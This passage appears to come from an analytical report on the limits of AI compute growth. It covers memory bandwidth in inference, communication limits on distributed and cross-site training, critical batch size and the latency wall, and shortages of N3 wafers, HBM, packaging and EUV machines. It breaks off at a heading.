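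Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to keep widening, but the evidence from recent chips is mixed. The B200's bandwidth is 2.4 times the H100's, almost the same as its gain in 8-bit speed. For Rubin, Madhavan and colleagues assume 22 TB/s and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. On those figures, the gap has widened by about 7% a year since the H100, compared with 17% a year from 2012 to 2022. But eight HBM4 stacks at the speed Ma and Patterson list would deliver only 16 TB/s, and at that bandwidth the gap would have widened almost as fast as it did from 2012 to 2022.

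Moving data also takes energy. Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 GB a second on 40 watts, or about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At that rate, reading the example's 70 GB of parameters takes about 1.7 joules, while the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.05 joules at the H100's peak efficiency. If 300 users share each reading, the energy for reading falls to about 0.006 joules per token, so batching saves electricity as well as time. Long contexts lose much of that saving, because reading the 16 GB for one agent takes about 0.4 joules per token, however many other users the server has.

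Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory became about 35% more expensive per unit of capacity and per unit of bandwidth from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make and package. The price per gigabyte of ordinary memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025, before a shortage pushed up all memory prices in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis in which memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components.

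Denser memory chips used to bring costs down, but that progress has slowed. The capacity of a single memory die used to quadruple every three to six years. The next fourfold increase, starting from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years.

### Ma and Patterson's proposals

Ma and Patterson, both at Google DeepMind, argue that today's AI chips are badly matched to decode. They want designers to focus on improving memory and reducing the delay in links between chips, instead of adding more FLOP/s.

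Cerebras and Groq tried an alternative, filling their chips with SRAM, a very fast memory that sits on the processor die. But SRAM takes up a lot of space, and language models soon outgrew it, so both companies later had to add external memory.

Ma and Patterson's first proposal is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack, and deliver data at the same speed. But flash takes microseconds to start reading and wears out with repeated writes. It would suit a model's parameters, which don't change during inference, while the stored context of an active conversation would stay in ordinary high-bandwidth memory. SanDisk and SK Hynix are developing high-bandwidth flash.

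Another option is to put processors closer to the memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that processors on a separate die near the memory could get two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Processors on the memory die itself could get five to ten times the usual figure, but software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. Ma and Patterson prefer separate dies, which allow pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes.

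Designers could also put arithmetic circuits into the bottom layer of a memory stack. This would leave bandwidth unchanged but cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. Heat is a problem for any stacked design, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the circuits could run slowly and stay cooler.

Their last proposal, links with shorter delays, matters because large models no longer fit on one chip. Ma and Patterson present all four proposals as research directions and call some of their figures "ballpark". Their paper is good evidence that memory limits decode, but weaker evidence about how soon better memory will arrive.

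### The Inference Performance Index

If memory limits inference and improves more slowly than arithmetic, the world's capacity to run AI agents should grow more slowly than its total FLOP/s. Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to measure inference capacity more directly. Unlike H100-equivalents, the index accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch combined it with data on chip sales to estimate total capacity.

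Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists 4.6x growth in agentic capacity in a year, against 2.6x for 8-bit compute. Each unit of 8-bit compute therefore came with about 1.8 times as much capacity for running agents as a year earlier, which is the opposite of what the memory wall would suggest.

Faster memory alone is unlikely to explain this, since the B200 has about as much bandwidth per unit of 8-bit compute as the H100. Larger memories and better links between chips are more plausible causes. The B300 has 288 GB of memory, compared with 192 GB for the B200, at almost the same bandwidth. Nvidia also sells both chips in racks of 72, which can hold a large model and still have room for many conversations.

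SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* supports this explanation by comparing two such racks. The newer rack does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast and costs 1.2 times as much per hour, so faster arithmetic alone would yield at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The measured figure reached 2.31 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to memory capacity, because the newer rack could split the work among its chips in a way that didn't fit in the older one's memory.

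Tests with agents show even larger jumps. AgentPerf, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, replays real sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. The difference is 41-fold, although the newer chip's memory is only about twice as large and 1.7 times as fast. Such a jump is possible when a model fills most of the older system's memory, leaving little room for conversations.

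The index is therefore strong evidence against the claim that memory has recently made inference capacity grow more slowly than FLOP/s. But it is consistent with Ma and Patterson's claim that decode is memory-bound. If memory and communication were the bottleneck, improving them should make useful capacity grow faster than FLOP/s, as it did.

It is less clear that the gain can continue. The estimate covers a single year, when buyers were moving from servers with eight chips to racks with 72, and a step of that size is hard to repeat every year. A single index also can't represent all agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that how much arithmetic is needed per unit of bandwidth or memory capacity varies widely with the task, the model and the software. A chip that does well with long coding sessions may be a poor choice for short chats.

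Even growth of 4.6x a year may not be enough to meet demand. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. They tested prompts of 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens and required at least 35 tokens a second for each user. They concluded that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply and that a shortage was probably near, above all for agents with long contexts. They expected the shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which need less memory.

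## Communication between chips and between sites

Data also has to move between chips, because a large training run uses many thousands of them and each needs results from the others. If chips spend more time waiting for data as their number grows, each added chip contributes less to a single run. This could limit the largest training run, but not the total stock of installed chips, because a company can give its chips separate jobs.

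### How developers split a training run

In each training step, the chips pass a batch of text forward through the model's layers and compare the model's predictions with the actual text. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter. After updating the parameters, they can start the next step.

Developers divide this work in four ways and usually combine them:

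| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it has to send |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and a share of the batch | Its gradient, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every layer | Partial results in every layer, forward and back |
| Pipeline parallelism | Several consecutive layers | The result for each token, where its layers end |
| Expert parallelism | Some experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's intermediate result, to the chips that hold the chosen expert |

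The three kinds of parallelism move very different amounts of data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for these amounts. The figures here are for the dense model from the previous section, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and assume that each layer passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. With data parallelism, each copy of the model receives about 280 GB per step, however many tokens it processes. With pipeline parallelism, 16 KB per token crosses each boundary between stages in each direction. With tensor parallelism, each chip receives about 5 MB per token.

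If eight B200s share every layer, the arithmetic for one token takes them about 12 microseconds at peak 8-bit speed. Madhavan and colleagues list link speeds per chip of 900 GB a second within a rack and 50 GB a second between racks. The 5 MB takes about 6 microseconds within a rack, so the chips can receive it while they calculate. Between racks it would take about 100 microseconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of closely linked chips. These groups are hard to enlarge because copper cables at current signal speeds reach only about a metre.

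Pipeline parallelism sends little data between chips but can leave some of them idle, since the chips holding the last group of layers must wait for the first tokens to arrive. With eight groups and a batch cut into 32 pieces, a simple schedule wastes 7/39 of the time, or 18%. Newer schedules can remove almost all of this waste.

Fast networks are also expensive. In *RailX*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate that the internal network accounts for about 30% of the price of a 72-chip Nvidia rack, and that a conventional network between racks adds another 22%. They propose a design that links more than 100,000 chips with optical switches, at less than a tenth of the usual cost for the bandwidth needed to combine gradients. No one has yet built it at that scale.

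### The critical batch size

A larger batch lets more chips work at once, and the run needs fewer steps to get through the same data. But each gradient is an estimate from the text in the batch. Once the batch is large enough to make that estimate accurate, more text adds little, and the model still has to take many steps one after another.

The critical batch size marks this point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use the following relationship for the tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

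tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

Dividing the tokens by the batch size gives the number of steps:

| Batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Steps, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 1.25 | 5 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| 16 times critical | 17 | 1.06 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical batch size to four times that size takes 2.5 times as much compute and reduces the number of training steps by only 38%.

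### The latency wall

Every step takes some minimum time, because chips need a few microseconds to start a calculation and to exchange results, however little data is involved. These delays limit how much training fits into a fixed period:

1. A run on D tokens with batch size B takes D ÷ B steps in sequence.
2. In each step, data passes through all L layers forward and back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If each has a minimum delay t, a step takes at least 4 × L × t.
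3. The run therefore lasts at least (D ÷ B) × 4 × L × t, even with unlimited chips.
4. If the developer has time T, the run can use at most D = B × T ÷ (4 × L × t) tokens.
5. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a common guide to the best use of training compute, a model should have about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D, or 0.3 × D².

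Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and a three-month training run. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into the run. Those steps process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters. This puts the latency wall at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 40,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

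The wall rises with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch raises it fourfold. Halving either the delay or the number of layers also raises it fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore warn that their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

Bandwidth becomes a problem at much smaller scales than these delays do. As developers spread a model over more chips, each chip has less arithmetic to do for every byte it receives. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s in eight-chip servers and searched for the best combination of the four methods at each size. Utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain when runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse models.

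If training runs grew 5x a year, they would go from Grok 4's size to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over two years. Growth would not stop there, because ten times as many chips still provide roughly five times as much useful compute while bandwidth is the bottleneck. Extra chips add nothing only once the minimum delays become the bottleneck.

In 2024, Epoch AI also estimated the latency wall, at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. The two results are similar, but they do little to confirm each other because the effects of their very different assumptions happen to cancel out. One of Epoch's calculations, which put the wall at 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, assumed a batch 15 times as large, a run three times as long and more than three times the delay per layer. Its figures also imply about 850 layers instead of 100. The estimates also aren't independent, since Erdil worked at Epoch and Epoch used his and Schneider-Joseph's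 measurement of the delay within a chip.

### What has changed since 2024

The batch size of 4 million tokens now looks far too small. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, which alone would raise the wall about 250-fold. But DeepSeek-V3 is also sparse, with about 18 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token, and in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula that sparsity lowers the wall 18-fold. Together, the two changes raise the wall about 14-fold, to near 3 × 10³² FLOP.

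Research on the critical batch size points to even larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected it to grow only with the sixth root of training compute. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that it grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) derives the same rule by assuming that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the steps already taken. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also attributes most of the growth to the amount of data.

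Epoch AI extrapolated Bergsma and colleagues' rule to a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion. If developers could use such batches without adding layers, the wall for dense models would rise to about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The supply of electricity would limit training long before that. But the rule is based on models with at most a few billion parameters, so a frontier run lies far outside the tested range.

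*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that if a sparse model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert sees only about 3% of the batch. The experts can therefore handle very large batches, and the parts that process every token are more likely to limit batch size. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best batch size differs between a dense model and a very sparse one, even with the same data and number of active parameters. Batch-size rules fitted to dense models may therefore be wrong for sparse ones. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a model that is 16 times sparser needs batches at least four times as large to keep the wall where it was.

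Hardware has improved too, mainly because Nvidia now links 72 chips closely instead of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula can be applied to such a group as if it were one large chip. With the specifications that Madhavan and colleagues list, the point at which efficiency falls rises about 17-fold for the B200 and about tenfold for Rubin, to between 2 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Rubin gains less because its arithmetic has improved much more than its links between racks. This calculation is rough, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own simulation gave a similar figure, 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, for H100s all linked at the speed used within a server.

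Communication is therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing in the next few years, but it could make them more expensive, especially if chips keep improving faster than the network between racks.

### Reinforcement learning

The calculations above apply to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, many copies of the model attempt tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to favour the better ones. The copies send back text and scores and occasionally receive new parameters, but they don't need to exchange gradients while they work.

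The copies can keep working with slightly outdated parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that developers often let them fall two to five updates behind so that sending new parameters doesn't interrupt the work. The start-up Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, so the machines that needed to exchange gradients used only about a fifth of the total. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, the limits on pretraining affect a smaller share of the total.

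Reinforcement learning has its own delays, however, because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, so only about 8,600 can run one after another in 100 days. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't shorten any single attempt. The copies still need fast links within each server or rack if the model is too large for one chip.

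### Training across distant sites

Developers who can't get enough electricity in one place could spread a training run over several sites. With data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and only has to exchange gradients with the others once per step. The exchanges that take place in every layer stay within the site. Signals take milliseconds to travel between cities, thousands of times longer than the delays behind the latency wall, but this affects only the gradient exchange.

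Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, works through a 10-gigawatt example. It has 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together they hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens:

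- **Time per step:** with batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.
- **Data per step:** a gradient of 72 trillion two-byte numbers is about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits). A connection of 6 petabits a second carries it in about 190 milliseconds.
- **Distance:** the signals take another 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre.

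The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of each step. A connection of this size would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates the whole network would cost only $410 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

The 5% figure leaves out two difficulties. Epoch assumes that engineers have solved communication within each site, although the run is larger than the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected H100 clusters to lose efficiency. The design also uses the full critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. Halving the batch would cut that to 1.5 times the minimum. It would also double the share of time spent on exchanges, to about 9%, but the run would still reach the same performance about a fifth sooner. The design is therefore far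 from optimal, but it makes a good case that distance alone is not a serious obstacle.

Developers have already tried training across sites, though on a scale far below 23 sites and 10 gigawatts. According to Epoch, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one.

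### Training over the internet

The same method is impractical without dedicated fibre. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits a second, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train. Several groups therefore let each participant train alone for many steps before combining the results. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, participants can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts the data they send 500-fold with only a small loss of performance.

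The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Participants can also send gradients with fewer bits or leave out the smallest changes, but these methods also reduce quality, and no one has tested them all together at large scale.

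The best-known example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens. Its participants worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results. The run used 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest pretraining runs of this kind have reached about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Import AI (2025) counted 18 contributors to INTELLECT-2 in America, Australia and Northern Europe soon after the run started.

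The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20x a year since 2020, four times as fast as for frontier runs. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that these runs will catch up this decade, because they would need to attract an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day run would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training over the internet therefore lets small groups pool their chips, but offers little to a frontier developer short of compute.

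### Why developers still prefer large sites

Large companies can afford dedicated fibre, but they still have good reasons to put their chips in one place. Epoch AI points out that long connections add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save progress. Building in several states also means dealing with different permits, regulations and labour markets. A single site can also run any method that works across distant sites, and future methods might need more communication than distant sites can handle.

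Companies are therefore planning very large campuses. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Microsoft plans to link large data centres in different regions to train models across them, but its site in Wisconsin alone is due to use several gigawatts. Epoch expects companies to build the largest sites they can and to spread training runs over several regions only when they need more than about 10 gigawatts. If so, a shortage of electricity at one location would make large training runs more complicated but would not limit their size.

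## How many AI chips can be manufactured

Splitting a training run across several sites reduces the power each site needs, but the run needs just as many chips. Every AI chip requires a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and the scarcest of the three determines how many chips the industry can finish.

### From wafer to shipment

TSMC makes logic dies on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. It builds up the circuits in layers and then cuts the wafer into dies. About 60 dies the size of the H100's fit on one wafer, and some are defective. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make memory dies on separate wafers and stack eight or twelve dies to form one unit of HBM. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a single package using its CoWoS process.

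Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory has to arrive before packaging begins. If installation takes another three to six months, the chip is first used seven to ten months after its logic dies were made. A chip factory, or fab, that opens in mid-2027 would therefore add no working compute until 2028.

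### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch compared the world's supply of each part with the amount Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for the chips they made in 2025. To estimate the supply of advanced logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90% of the market. For memory it used Micron's estimates of total HBM sales, and for packaging, industry estimates of TSMC's capacity.

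To estimate demand, Epoch started with each company's chip sales and added Nvidia's and AMD's growing inventories. It then used die sizes, defect rates and memory per chip to calculate how much of each part those chips had required.

| Part | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four companies | Most they could gain by taking the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | About 12% | 8x |
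| HBM | $31.6 billion | Over 90% | 1.1x |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Over 90% | 1.1x |

A high share can indicate a bottleneck, for the reason given in the last column. AI companies could have obtained far more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but almost nobody else was using the packaging or the HBM. To make many more chips, the industry had to build new capacity for both. Epoch concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks in 2025.

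This reasoning works well for packaging, where Epoch compared use with capacity, but is weaker for memory, where it compared purchases with total sales. Few products other than AI chips use HBM, so the four companies would buy most of it even if half the production lines were idle. Their high share shows that they couldn't take HBM from other buyers, but showing that HBM was scarce requires other evidence, such as prices.

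The low share for logic can also be misleading because it is an average over several manufacturing processes. AI companies can use a small part of the total and still compete fiercely for one process.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. These figures are from the middle of the estimates that Epoch used.

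### The N3 shortage of 2026

In 2025 TSMC still made most AI chips on its 5-nanometre family of processes (N5) and used its 3-nanometre family (N3) mainly for phone and PC chips. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to N3, which AMD had already adopted. The CPUs and network chips in the same racks increasingly use N3 too.

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving production steps to other fabs. TSMC can't add machines fast enough because it first needs more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC will fall short of demand for about two years.

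One reason is that TSMC was slow to invest. The rush for AI chips began in late 2022, but the company's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

The percentages come from SemiAnalysis' own model, but TSMC's accounts are consistent with them. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that N3 grew from 25% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while N5 fell from 36% to 28%. TSMC's smartphone revenue still rose 10% from the second quarter to the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Some phone chips are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process (N2), which frees N3 capacity for AI.

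The wafer shortage came earlier than some forecasters expected. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) correctly named packaging and HBM as the first bottlenecks. But he thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, because AI would need at most about 40% of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. He treated the two processes as one pool, so he missed the possibility that nearly every AI chip designer would want N3 at once.

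TSMC has since changed its plans. It normally stops adding much capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that it made an exception for N3:

- A new fab in southern Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027, and another in the first half of 2028.
- TSMC's second fab in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027.
- Its second fab in Japan should start making N3 chips in 2028.
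- In its existing fabs, TSMC is converting some N5 equipment to N3.

TSMC plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Little of the new N3 capacity can produce working AI chips before 2028, except the capacity that comes from converted equipment.

Until then, AI companies can get more chips mainly by taking manufacturing capacity from phones. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At the 8-bit speed that Madhavan and colleagues assume for Rubin, those chips equal about 6 million H100s, almost half of what the industry added in 2025. This estimate looks low, because it implies six or seven Rubins per wafer, and a wafer has room for the large dies of about 30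 Rubins. Defects and the other N3 chips in each rack may explain part of the difference.

AI chip production has kept growing despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Some of that increase may have come from Google getting N3 capacity that would otherwise have gone to other customers, so it is weak evidence of growth in the world's total.

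Packaging is also still in short supply. Chiam and colleagues described the shortage in March 2026 as easing, because TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers require. But in October, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei said that demand for CoWoS packaging still exceeded supply, according to NOWnews. If TSMC builds only enough packaging capacity for its wafers, both can easily run short at the same time.

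### The memory shortage

More logic dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. HBM is made from the same kind of wafers as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers, but each bit takes up about three times as much wafer area. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Each additional gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory.

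Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the bits the industry needs in 2026, but roughly a quarter of the wafer area. Memory makers could produce much more HBM by making less ordinary memory. But AI servers also need ordinary memory, in growing amounts. Nvidia's new Vera processor comes with 1,536 GB, three times as much as its predecessor.

Chiam and colleagues also consider a 25% fall in consumer device sales, which would free a number of ordinary memory bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The wafers used for those bits would hold only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, so HBM output could rise by about 20% to 27%. Chiam and colleagues expect sales to fall by only 10% to 15% and think memory makers have already planned for that.

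High prices for ordinary memory also discourage manufacturers from converting their lines to HBM. In early 2026, some ordinary memory was at least as profitable as HBM. Customers have responded by offering more for HBM. Micron has sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices than in 2026, which narrows the profit gap, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* (2026) reports.

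How much a limited supply of HBM constrains AI compute depends on the design of the chips. Rubin has 1.5 times the B200's memory but about 3.5 times its 8-bit speed, so it needs about 33 GB per H100-equivalent, compared with 77 GB for the B200. The same supply of HBM therefore supports more than twice as many FLOP/s with Rubin as with the B200. That advantage will shrink with Rubin Ultra, the planned successor, which has about four times Rubin's memory. Companies that mostly run agents also need the memory itself, so higher speed compensates less for limited HBM in their case.

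Memory prices show that supply is scarce. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by a high-twenties percentage in the third quarter of 2026. SK hynix (2026) reports an operating profit of 80% of revenue. Production costs are therefore only a small part of the price, and buyers are paying for scarcity. The bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027 and estimates that memory already accounts for about a third of spending on AI data centres, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). If all memory prices doubled and other prices stayed the same, a fixed data-centre budget would buy a quarter less.

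Memory makers expect the shortage to last for years:

- **SK hynix** expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029. Customers want twice as much HBM as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).
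- **Micron** expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026 and sees no date by which supply will catch up.

Manufacturers benefit when customers fear a shortage, so these forecasts need other evidence, and contracts provide some. SK hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and Micron's customers have committed $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits. But "effectively sold out" also includes orders under negotiation, and customers who worry about shortages may ask for more than they need. The evidence for these forecasts is therefore fairly strong through 2028 but much weaker for 2030.

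DRAM supply is growing. SK hynix expects to sell about 25% more DRAM by volume in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third. It plans to run its M15X fab at full capacity by the end of the year and to have a new site at Yongin fully operating in 2027. Micron is also spending more on construction, but Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that most of the additional money will speed up the construction of cleanroom space for late 2028 and beyond.

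### Fabs and EUV machines as a long-term limit

Production of AI compute can grow if chips do more per square millimetre of silicon, factories make more wafers, or a larger share of those wafers goes to AI. Growth from a larger share is limited, because once 86% of N3 wafers go to AI, switching the rest would increase AI's supply by only 16%.

AI has more room to grow in advanced logic as a whole, where it used 12% of wafers in 2025. If new compute keeps growing 2.5x a year, compute per square millimetre of chip grows 1.35x (the trend Dean uses), and output of advanced wafers grows 1.25x, AI's share of those wafers has to grow about 1.5x a year. It would reach 100% around 2031, or around 2030 if wafer output grew only 1.15x a year, as Dean assumed. After that, new compute could grow only as fast as chip improvements and wafer output allow, which is about 1.7x a year (1.35 × 1.25).

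Growth in wafer output eventually depends on EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and makers of logic and memory chips compete for them.

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026. It intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, which implies about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML now thinks even this won't satisfy demand and is looking for ways to make more in 2028.

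Chip output depends on all the machines in service, so it can keep growing even when ASML's deliveries are flat. As an illustration, suppose that chipmakers had 300 machines at the end of 2025 and that ASML delivers 110 a year from 2028 on:

| Year | New machines | Machines in service at year end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 1.22x |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 1.23x |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 1.24x |
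| 2029 | 110 | 670 | 1.20x |
| 2030 | 110 | 780 | 1.16x |

Even after its large expansion, ASML would increase the number of machines by only about a fifth each year. Better machines would raise capacity somewhat further. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on this argument. It projects that growth in global AI compute, historically 3.4x a year and now about 2.2x, will slow to 1.25x a year by 2031, mainly because of limited EUV capacity. Total capacity would grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. The projection follows work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published, so it is not an independent check on that group's views.

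The 1.25x figure may understate growth in computing power, because Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts and newer chips do more with each watt. If the growth rate also refers to gigawatts and chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, total computing power would still grow about 1.75x a year in 2031. Dean likewise expected growth in AI chip production, measured by silicon area, to slow to about 1.25x a year after 2027. Combined with his trend for chip improvement, that gives about 1.7x a year in computing power. Both forecasts therefore describe much slower growth than today's, but not close to a halt.

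Europe 2031 checks its projection against the number of EUV machines. It assumes that about 700 will be in service by 2031 and calculates that they could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The projected growth would use about 40% of that. ASML's latest plans may well lead to more than 700 machines, as in the table above, so the projected growth looks achievable if AI gets such a large share. EUV alone can't explain why growth would fall as low as 1.25x, because AI could still take a larger share in 2031. Memory, packaging or fab construction must also contribute to the slowdown.

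### What could ease the limit

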